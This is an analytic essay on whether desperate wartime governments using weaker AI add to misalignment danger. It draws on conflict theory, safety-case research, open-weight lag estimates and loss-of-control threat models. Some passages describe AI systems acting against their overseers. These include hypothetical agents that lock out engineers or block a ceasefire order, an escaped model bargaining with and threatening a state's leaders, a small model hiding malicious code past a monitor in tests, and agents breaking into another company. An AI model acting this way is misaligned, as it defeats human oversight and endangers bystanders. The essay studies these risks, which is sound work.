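# Whether Reckless Use of Weaker AI Poses a Smaller Misalignment Danger

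## The claim that weak AI limits the harm of reckless use

A government that is losing a war may turn to artificial intelligence for help it cannot get elsewhere. It might let an AI agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, run its military networks, choose targets for its drones or break into the enemy's power grid. It may also skip precautions that a government under less pressure would take, such as long testing, human approval of each important step and a reliable way to switch the agent off. AI safety researchers worry about such cases because the agent might pursue aims its operators never intended, and the harm might reach people who have no part in the war.

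One reply is that this danger is small because actors willing to take wild risks with AI would rarely have models capable enough to make those risks serious. A handful of developers own the frontier models, the most capable of the day, and a besieged government would probably have to use something worse. A worse agent may blunder, but on this view it could not escape from the people who run it or cause a catastrophe.

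### Why losing leaders take bad bets

The idea that desperate leaders take the worst risks predates the worry about AI. Political scientists call it gambling for resurrection when a leader takes a risky course with poor average prospects because defeat is otherwise nearly certain and further losses would do the leader little harm.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explained why a head of state might prolong a failing foreign war. He knows much more about the war than the public that can remove him. The public cannot tell whether the war looked sensible when he chose it, so it has to judge him by the outcome. Removing leaders who do badly deters reckless wars, but it also leads a leader whose war is failing to fight on when a well-informed public would stop, because stopping would cost him his office.

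As an invented example, suppose a president values staying in office at 100, a quiet retirement at 40, and prison or death at 0. He can settle now on poor terms, or try a desperate measure with a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of total defeat followed by prison. The desperate measure is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 to him. If settling means retirement, he settles, since 40 is more than 20. If his rivals will jail him even after a mild defeat, settling is worth 0 to him, so he gambles. Suppose also that a settlement would save 30% of what the country was fighting for, while the gamble would save everything or nothing. The gamble then saves only 20% on average, so a president who expects jail either way gains from a choice that is worse for his country. Neither calculation includes harm to people in other countries.

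How a leader expects to live after defeat therefore matters as much as how close defeat is, so not every government that is losing a war is a desperate actor. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans, 2000) compared what happens to the leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes after they lose a war. Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also face exile, prison or death whether the defeat was moderate or disastrous. Wars that such regimes were losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans describes mixed regimes as coalitions of competing groups that shut much of the population out of power, and he expects both democracies and autocracies to leave a war they are not winning sooner than mixed regimes do. Prorok (2013) argued that in civil wars, leaders whom people hold responsible for the fighting have a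 stronger incentive to gamble, and *Peace at What Price?* (2015) applies a similar idea to states at war.

The gamble can also take the form of a new weapon. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, defined a gamble as any choice that deliberately widens the spread of possible outcomes, and they gave a new weapon or strategy as an example. In their model a leader needs the support of most of a group of *n* people, and each backs the leader with a probability *s* that rises with the share of the dispute the country wins. The leader's chance of staying in office is then roughly

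Φ(√*n* × (*s* − ½)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Take the simplest case, in which *s* equals the share won, and let *n* be 200. A leader heading for a 30% share has about a 0.2% chance of survival. A coin-flip between a 60% share and nothing has the same average for the country, yet it lifts the leader's chance to about 46%. Higher up the curve the incentive reverses, and a leader who is comfortably ahead avoids risk. Nothing in this depends on temperament, or on the public being badly informed as it is in Downs and Rocke's account.

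Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to let its submarines sink ships without restriction. By then the German leadership expected to lose a long war, and it feared that a poor peace would bring down the political order at home. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had resisted the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble. The high command expected the plan to bring the United States into the war and wanted it anyway. When the chancellor asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked him where Germany would stand by autumn without the submarines. In April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war. Goemans and Fey picked this case because it mattered so much, and they concede that one case cannot replace a statistical test. It does show a government choosing a weapon because its results were uncertain.

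The same reasoning explains why harm to outsiders may count for so little. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (1999) describes a leader who sees losing office as the same kind of catastrophe as huge loss of life among his own people and enemy civilians. A small chance that an AI agent does damage abroad will hardly affect such a leader's decision.

Whether the pattern carries over to AI is less certain. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) traced how civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states could lead to loss of control, meaning that people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. Time pressure and scarcity favour hasty deployment. In a long war, a state whose institutions have worn down may replace missing officers and officials with AI, giving it information and authority. They call this the most speculative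 part of their analysis and attach no numbers to it. They also note that armies want weapons that behave predictably, which works against reckless deployment. That seems right for most armies most of the time, but a leader who expects prison either way has a reason to accept an unpredictable weapon.

### Kinds of failure and kinds of weakness

Suppose a government has put an AI agent in charge of its railways and power lines, and something goes badly wrong. This could be misalignment, in which the agent pursues aims or methods its operator did not intend and would reject. For example, an agent ordered to keep the trains running finds that engineers cause delays when they pause it, so it locks them out. It could also be malfunction, in which an error or breakdown causes harm with no unintended aim behind it, as when a faulty sensor reports a fire and the agent cuts the power to a hospital.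 Or it could be misuse, in which the human operator wanted the harm, as when a minister tells the agent to black out a rebellious town and it does.

The claim that weak AI limits the harm of reckless use is about misalignment. A weak agent can clearly still malfunction or carry out a cruel order. But misalignment and malfunction are hard to tell apart from outside. If an agent deletes a database, the data is gone whether the agent misread its instructions or was removing an obstacle to its task.

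The word "weak" is also ambiguous. A model can be weak relative to the frontier, meaning clearly behind the best models of its day, or weak in absolute terms, meaning unable to do particular things, such as break into a well-defended server, whatever other models can do. A model can become weak in the relative sense without losing any abilities, because the frontier moves. In a field that improves quickly, a government that runs last year's best model has a weak system by this year's ranking, but possibly a stronger one than anybody in the world had two years before.

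### The argument in numbered steps

With those terms in hand, the reply becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The actors closest to defeat are the most reckless users of AI. They give it broad permissions (accounts, machines, money or weapons that it may use without asking) and few safeguards, and they accept risks that others would bear.
2. Those actors can reach only weaker AI systems.
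3. Weaker AI systems cannot escape human control or cause a catastrophe, even if they are misaligned.
4. So the recklessness of desperate actors adds little to the danger from misaligned AI.

Premise 3 is a form of what safety researchers call an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

The word "weaker" changes meaning between premises 2 and 3. The evidence for premise 2, such as the measured lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, concerns weakness relative to the frontier. Premise 3 is plausible only for systems that are weak in absolute terms. The argument therefore works only while the best system a desperate actor can get is less capable than a catastrophe requires. If the frontier keeps rising and the lag stays the same, desperate actors will eventually be able to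 get a system that is capable enough, and the argument provides no way to estimate when.

"Catastrophe" is too broad a word as well, because it covers at least three outcomes that demand very different things of an AI system:

- **Takeover.** AI systems gain power over human society that people cannot take back.
- **A lasting population of uncontrolled agents.** Copies of an agent run on machines whose owners never agreed to it, pay their own way and survive attempts to remove them. They need not rule anything.
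- **A single large disaster.** One event, such as a missile strike or a national blackout, kills many people or wrecks a country. The agent may stop or break down the next day.

Premise 3 is most convincing for takeover, which would presumably require outwitting many alert and well-equipped people. It is least convincing for a single disaster, where much depends on what the operator has already connected the agent to. We could prove that a model could never take over the world and still know almost nothing about whether it might fire missiles that a frightened general had put under its command.

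Most of the objections target premise 3. One is that permissions can substitute for ability, since an agent that already has the passwords does not need the skill to steal them. Another is that an agent can do great damage without being clever, by repeating an ordinary mistake at machine speed while nobody watches. A third, about the lasting population, is that modestly capable agents might copy themselves to new machines faster than people can remove them from old ones.

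Premise 2 faces the objection that desperate actors may not stay behind. Developers may release strong models openly, or a state may steal one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of a race between states to build AI far beyond human ability, argues that the losing states would foresee the result and could resort to espionage or military intervention well before the race ended. If a state obtained the parameters of a frontier model through espionage, premise 2 would immediately fail. Kempkey and colleagues focus on this premise too. All their loss-of-control pathways depend on smaller actors getting highly capable AI, which comes close to granting premise 3. They do not forecast when that might happen.

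A critic of premise 1 can say that the leaders of the race may be just as careless as the desperate. *The Manhattan Trap* gives a reason to expect this: racing states have an incentive to move resources from control research to capabilities research. This objection weakens the argument less than it first appears to, because even if the leading developers are reckless too, the recklessness of the desperate may still add little to a danger that was already large.

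The claim that weaker models misbehave more often than strong ones contradicts none of the premises. It is about how likely a system is to act against instructions, while premise 3 is about what the system could achieve if it did. A tendency to misbehave becomes important once premise 3 has failed for some other reason.

### When the desperate actor's system is not weak

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how misaligned AI systems could concretely overpower humanity. One of Shulman's answers bypasses premise 2. He said that if the great powers distrust one another, those that lag behind might trade a great deal for access to the most advanced AI. A misaligned system that had already seized control of its own servers could copy its parameters out and offer its services to one of them. He named North Korea as an example of a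 country at odds with the rest of the world, and said China or Russia might get such an offer too. The state would provide a site and labour for robots or server farms under the AI's control, and the AI would provide technology to help the state catch up. Trust would be a problem, but the AI could deliver some benefits that the state could verify at once, and it could warn that another government would accept if this one refused.

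Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he could imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang in need of servers. Shulman replied, "One might hope that," and then listed pressures such an AI could apply, including threats against the country, threats against the leader's life, and persuasion more skilled than that of the best human negotiators. The literature on losing leaders suggests a simpler answer, which Shulman did not give: a ruler who expects to die after a defeat would not have to be stupid to make such a deal with an AI. The German leadership made the same calculation in January 1917, when it decided to resume unrestricted submarine warfare.

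In this scenario the desperate state, North Korea, ends up with a frontier system, so it doesn't matter whether premise 3 is true of weak ones. But the accident begins when a leading developer loses control of its best model, before North Korea hears of it. North Korea then gives the escaped system land, electricity and protection, which could make a containable accident permanent.

That fits what Shulman said earlier in the same conversation, when Patel suggested that the actor to fear might be the least careful one, with the worst security and the least work on alignment. "There may be elements of that," Shulman replied, before discussing the leading developers. The largest training runs might stay with a few companies in the United States and allied countries, under common rules, but those rules might still be too lax because people would use the threat of future competition as a reason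 to compromise on safety. Companies within months of one another would each be tempted to take a chance that a rival was going to take anyway. He wanted governments to limit that race. His view lends some support to the conclusion that desperate actors are not the main problem, but it does so by treating the strongest developers as the problem. It does not address the more ordinary case of a losing government that receives no offer from an escaped AI and has only a model it can download. For that government, the argument depends entirely on premise 3.

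## How capability, permissions and supervision combine into danger

AI developers can argue that a new model is safe to release because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is a claim like premise 3. Researchers have worked out what evidence that claim would need, and their work provides the best defence of premise 3.

### The inability argument in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI and described four kinds of argument, using the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service says it is safe (deference).

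An inability argument has to hold in any setting where the system might realistically end up, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, and even if the developer publishes the model and users remove every restriction. A defender of premise 3 needs this kind of argument, because if the best model a losing government can get is too weak to cause serious harm, it doesn't matter that the government failed to restrict it.

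The argument starts with a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses as an attacker would. The team lists ways the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. Testing those directly would be dangerous, so the team designs easier proxy tasks that any system capable of causing the catastrophe should manage. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the worry is that an AI might earn money and copy itself across the internet until it has the resources to do great damage. The proxy task is opening an account on a website for paid piecework. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of the task, in case it has abilities that ordinary testing misses. If the model still fails, the developer has to argue that this training would have revealed the ability, that the model will not acquire it later, and that the red team was about as inventive as a real attacker.

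Clymer and colleagues rated these tests as practical and potentially very strong evidence, but expected them to stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy could probably also make money and copy itself online. They also wanted a wide margin of safety, because a better harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act) can make a model more capable after testing. A wartime government would have strong reason to build the best harness it could.

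Later work broadly agrees about where the argument is useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot add to the risk of cyberattacks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, because the methods for showing it are fairly well established, and that later ones will need other arguments. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that control will eventually fail too. Developers would then have to argue that a system capable of harm will not cause it.

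A developer can move from one argument to the next as its models improve, but the government in premise 1 has no other argument to move to, because it has already given up most of its controls and doesn't trust the model. Its model is safe only as long as it is unable to cause serious harm.

The most developed public example is Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind claimed that a misaligned AI could do severe harm covertly only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation, and used proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of the two. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers thought the case unusually clear but found no good evidence that severe harm requires that much stealth. They also could not tell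 whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworked the same case. Many of the objections it lists would defeat an argument based on inability alone, but they matter less once the case relies on controls and other safeguards, and the paper says there is good reason to remove the inability part altogether. That change might work for Google, but it would not help a government that has switched the controls off.

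### Why takeover needs a threshold of ability

Premise 3 is still convincing for takeover. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) summarises the usual argument that AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human will take control of the future, then lists gaps in it. They might do so quickly, by inventing powerful technology or by scheming, or gradually, because greater intelligence lets them gather more power and resources than people can. Both routes depend on an advantage over people that a weak system lacks.

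In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman said the critical step in a takeover is an AI taking over the computers it runs on, because the tools for training it, monitoring it and examining its reasoning run on computers too. People could still destroy the servers until the AI had a base that did not depend on humans or had gained control of society. Shulman pointed out that North Korea steals money around the world with cyber capabilities that are "puny" beside those of the United States or China, but he did not think an AI could build a nation-scale military just by stealing tens of billions of dollars.

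A modest gap in skill can make a large difference to the danger when a plan has many steps. Suppose a takeover needs ten things to go right. An agent that manages each one 90% of the time will complete all ten about 35% of the time, while an agent that manages each one half the time will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which real steps are not.

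Some measurements are consistent with this. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models and found little difference in their knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but much larger differences in hacking and in working alone on long tasks. The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, had roughly the same hazardous knowledge as the rest but was much worse at acting on it.

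METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside those companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. If that is right, weaker agents from the same period probably could not make one highly robust either.

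METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That review covers only the risks from automating research and development, and both assessments concern well-funded companies. A government that is losing a war may have much worse security.

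### Containment by stronger rivals

A rogue system that is quite capable in absolute terms could still pose a limited danger if it is weaker than frontier AI. Its opponents would have better AI, which they could use to find and repair the software flaws it would need to exploit, trace the machines it runs on, and cut those machines off or destroy them. In a war, the enemy of the government that lost control of the system would probably be willing to bomb that government's data centres anyway.

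This should work best against a slow attempt at takeover. It should also work against a small rogue deployment in a known place, though copies spread across thousands of ordinary computers would be harder to remove. It does little about a disaster that is over in an hour. The government might also protect the rogue system because it doesn't know it has lost control. If the agent still sends good reports from the front, the government will treat an attack on the agent's servers as an attack on its army.

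Stronger AI systems can help control a weaker rogue AI only if they are loyal. Shulman warned that using some AI systems to police others fails if all of them work together to take over. In that case, the strong systems might leave the weak rogue alone or use it, but the main danger would come from the strong systems.

### An invented model of serious incidents

Some of these considerations make the weak system look safer, while others make its reckless operator look more dangerous. A simple model can put them together. Let the expected number of serious incidents a year be

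*N* × *q* × (1 − *d*) × *s*,

where *N* is the number of runs (tasks the agent carries out), *q* is the chance that a run departs from what the operator intended, *d* is the chance that safeguards stop the departure, and *s* is the chance that it does serious harm if they don't. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Careful use of a strong system | Reckless use of a weak system |
|---|---|---|
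| Runs a year (*N*) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a departure (*q*) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chance safeguards stop it (*d*) | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Chance of serious harm otherwise (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| **Serious incidents a year** | **0.05** | **0.9** |
| Share of incidents that are catastrophic | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Catastrophes a year** | **0.005** | **0.00009** |

The strong system departs from its operator's wishes ten times a year, and safeguards stop nearly all of these departures, so it causes one serious incident every 20 years. The weak system departs 100 times a year, and safeguards stop only ten. Most of the other 90 do no harm, but nearly one a year does serious harm. By this count, the reckless user of a weak system is 18 times as dangerous.

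The strong system has fewer incidents than the weak one but causes about 56 times as many catastrophes, because a large share of its incidents are disastrous.

Both systems run the same number of times, so the number of runs does not affect the comparison. For serious incidents, the biggest difference between the systems is supervision. The weak system's departures are ten times as frequent and 90 times as likely to get past the safeguards, which outweighs their being 50 times less likely to do serious harm. If its operator could stop 95% of departures, the two systems would cause equally many serious incidents. For catastrophes, the comparison depends almost entirely on the share of incidents that become catastrophic. The two systems would cause equally many catastrophes if that share were about 1 in 180 for the weak system instead of 1 in 10,000.

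With these numbers, the strong system does more total harm if a catastrophe is more than about 174 times as bad as an ordinary serious incident. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators borrow a risk matrix from aviation, in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident falls as its severity rises. A regulator who followed that advice would probably worry more about the strong system.

The model's obvious weakness is that its inputs affect one another. For example, a more capable agent may be better at getting past safeguards, so *d* could fall as ability rises. The ten-to-one difference in *q* is also only an assumption, and experiments on how often weak and strong models misbehave could prove it wrong.

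Huang and colleagues multiplied factors of this kind for 13 real models, scoring each model on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evading monitoring. They ran 400 test cases in contained simulations and counted how often each model completed a harmful task without the monitor noticing. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, but the correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios.

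Capability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure. This is some evidence against judging danger from capability alone, though thirteen models is a small sample and simulations are not real accidents. The score also doesn't measure *s*, because it leaves out what the agent controls.

### Permissions as a substitute for ability

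To attack a power grid, an intruder has to get into the network, obtain an administrator's account, find the control system, learn how it works, avoid detection and send the harmful command. An agent that succeeds at each step half the time will complete all six less than 2% of the time. If the government has already put the agent in charge of the grid, it only has to send the command. Broad permissions can therefore raise *s* without any change in the model.

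*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, recommends that governments concentrate on where an AI system works, what it can access and what it has authority to do. It compares two army AI systems, one that transcribes old military documents and one that works in a targeting system. Neither is necessarily more likely to malfunction, but a malfunction in the targeting system would be much worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that how severe a loss of control could be depends partly on the AI's permissions and the importance of the systems it is connected to.

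Stix and colleagues chose this approach because researchers disagree about which abilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, and how much of each. They noted an apparent consensus among experts that 2025 models were not capable enough to cause one. But the disagreement is a problem for premise 3, because nobody can show that a system is safely below a threshold without knowing roughly where the threshold is.

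Ordinary software with privileged access has already caused widespread damage. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This took no stealth or cleverness, because the update had trusted access to all those machines. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites this failure and concludes that a widely used AI could also do severe harm merely by being unreliable.

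Permissions can change the result of the invented model as well. Suppose the weak agent commands missile batteries in just 100 of its 10,000 runs. In those runs, half of the departures that safeguards miss do serious harm, and one in ten of those incidents is catastrophic, the same figures as for the strong system. The expected number of catastrophes from these runs is

100 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 a year,

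which is nine times the figure for careful use of the strong system. The agent has become no more capable.

Broad permissions can lower *d* too. Stix and colleagues noted that an agent permitted to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer knowing. The usual remedy is to give a system only the access its task requires. A desperate government may find that too slow, or may want the agent because it can act without waiting for officers who are dead, exhausted or out of contact.

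A defender of premise 3 could reply that these are malfunctions, while premise 3 is about misalignment, and this is a fair reply to the CrowdStrike example. But suppose a government tells an agent to keep enemy aircraft out of its airspace, then agrees to a ceasefire that lets some of them in. The agent blocks the ceasefire order because it would interfere with the task, and keeps firing. This is misalignment, and it takes little more skill than the agent already needed to do its job.

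A better reply is that permissions can only hand over power the operator already has. An agent in charge of a militia's 30 drones can do only as much damage as 30 drones can, unless it is clever enough to obtain more or to provoke someone else into a larger war. So permissions cannot easily turn a weak system into one that takes over the world, but they could let it cause a single large disaster if the operator has enough firepower. The worst case would be a nuclear-armed state that is losing a war. Stix and colleagues would never let an AI directly control nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards. Premise 3 is therefore false for single disasters unless someone also limits what the weak system controls.

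### Early failures as warnings

Someone who accepts all this might still welcome some early failures. If weak systems fail first and do limited damage, governments and companies can learn from those failures before stronger systems arrive. On this view, reckless use of weak AI could even make the world safer.

Disclosed AI failures do attract attention. On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, along with patterns across the industry. Those agents belonged to a leading developer, and the companies involved had disclosed what happened. A government at war, however, would have strong reasons to hide a similar failure or blame it on enemy hackers, so outsiders might see a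 power station burning and never learn that an AI was involved.

People also have to draw the right lesson from small failures. Stix and colleagues suggested that small, contained failures might be "canaries in the coal mine" for bigger ones. They also worried that, without a clear definition of loss of control, alarm about minor incidents could make people more sceptical of the serious threat. People may also respond to a failure by seeking a better agent, as a general might if his weak one shelled the wrong village.

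Things could also go worse if the weak system doesn't fail. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case described how an organisation might rely too heavily on an AI model and let its defences decay, leaving gaps that a later model could exploit. For example, a weak agent might run a country's supply lines for a year without trouble, while the officers who used to check its orders leave for the front. The government would come to trust this arrangement, even though it was safe only because the model was weak. If the government then installed a stronger model, that model would inherit all the old permissions with nobody left to supervise it.

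I therefore give the warning argument some weight, but mostly for failures that happen in public, in countries with the resources to investigate them.

### Whether weak systems fail visibly

A weak system might also be easier to catch. It may leave traces, contradict itself or try something so clumsy that its operator notices and shuts it down. Google DeepMind's case depends on a version of this idea, since it assumes that severe harm requires stealth.

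Tests by Huang and colleagues make it harder to rely on monitoring to catch weaker models. One model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion parameters, while another, Kimi-k2.5, has about a trillion. Qwen3.5-27B completed the harmful task without the monitor noticing in 32% of cases. The monitor was another AI model, GPT-4.1, which read a record of everything the agent had done. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from Qwen3.5-27B lowered the rate only to 30%. When the researchers also retrained the agent to weaken its bad motives, the rate fell to 22%.

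These scenarios pushed the models hard towards misbehaviour. In one, the agent's instructions were to copy malicious code into a hidden folder before deleting the original. The 32% figure therefore shows that a fairly small model can do something harmful and get it past a monitor, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would try unprompted. A stronger monitor might also have caught more. But a desperate government may have no monitor at all, and then even a clumsy agent can go unnoticed.

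People may also notice a failure too late to stop it. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case cite this as an example, although the loss is below the $1 billion they used as their financial threshold for severe harm. The incident still shows how little time people may have to intervene. A weak agent that fails visibly is much safer if it manages a warehouse than if it can launch missiles, because nobody can recall a missile after noticing the failure.

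### How recklessness affects a stronger rival

The operator of a weak system could also do harm indirectly, by frightening a stronger opponent into dropping its own safeguards. Suppose the losing side lets its agents choose targets without human approval, so they can react in seconds. The stronger side still has officers checking each decision, and its commanders may conclude that the checks take too long.

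In the invented model, a change of this kind can add far more catastrophes than the weak system causes directly with its original permissions. If the stronger side's safeguards stop 90% of departures instead of 99%, its expected catastrophes rise from 0.005 to 0.05 a year. That increase of 0.045 is 500 times the weak system's original total of 0.00009. A fall from 99% to about 98.98% would add as many catastrophes as that original total. But if the weak agent commands missile batteries, it directly causes 0.045 a year, as many as the fall to 90% adds.

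It is much less clear whether the stronger side would react like this. Shulman told Patel that a country a year or two ahead in AI could hold back from building dangerous robot armies because it would still have time to spare. He expected countries to take such risks when the race was close. By that reasoning, a desperate opponent with clearly inferior AI gives the leader little reason to panic. The leader might even become more careful after watching the other side's agents fail.

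A side can be far behind in AI and still be dangerous on the battlefield. If its agents sink a few ships because they act faster than human officers, the stronger side may remove its own approval steps without waiting to find out whose model is better. The stronger side's caution also depends on what AI it believes its opponent has. It may be wrong about that because its wartime intelligence may be poor, particularly if the weaker side has just stolen or downloaded a new model.

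## How far behind the models open to a desperate actor are

A losing government can at least use the best open-weight model, if it has computers that can run it. It may do better by stealing a frontier model, or renting one under a false name until the developer notices. Premise 2 therefore depends mainly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose parameters developers keep private. Most estimates for 2026 put that lag between three and eight months.

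### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date.

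The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It used a generous rule, counting an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

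For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. Under the generous rule, it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because the margins of error overlap.

Epoch AI gave two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index doesn't include them. If the losing government's enemy can use those models, that enemy has a larger advantage than the published lag suggests.

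Newer figures on the lag differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days existing open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026 he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A few weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecast that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to as much as nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) harder.

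### The lag in hacking

To escape from its operator or break into an enemy's network, an agent needs hacking skill more than a high average score. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In one test, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technical novice to security expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. UK AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

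UK AISI estimated from these results a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier for hacking.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded system. When a model stalled, UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the results understate what those models can do.

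UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a stronger open-weight model the same month, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Moonshot AI later released the model's parameters, as TechInformed reported.

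Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. The most serious result lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best US models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. By October, GLM-5.3 had become the leading open-weight model, and Barry placed it six to seven months behind the frontier in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

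A government that needs a model's parameters may also have to wait for them after the model is announced. Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

### Why a lag means less than it seems to

Suppose frontier models reach some dangerous level of ability in month *T*, and open-weight models reach it *L* months later. From month *T* + *L*, a desperate government can download a model that is dangerously capable even though it is still behind the frontier, so premise 3 fails for the dangers that come with that level of ability. If *L* is six months, then six months into a two-year war the losing side can download models as capable as the frontier models were when the war began.

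Open-weight models may catch up with the models from February and March 2026 that METR thought could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. If the lag in the relevant skills is four to eight months, a government could download a comparable model by about the end of 2026. The wait might be longer, because METR examined internal models and most estimates measure the lag from public ones.

The gap varies by ability. The dates below for GPT-4 and o1-preview come from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compared models on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks, after Claude Mythos Preview.

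| Ability | First frontier system | First open-weight system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability of GPT-4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| Capable step-by-step reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks at the level of Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Completing The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 months |
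| Running any code through a flaw in V8 | Leading US models, by July 2026 | | |

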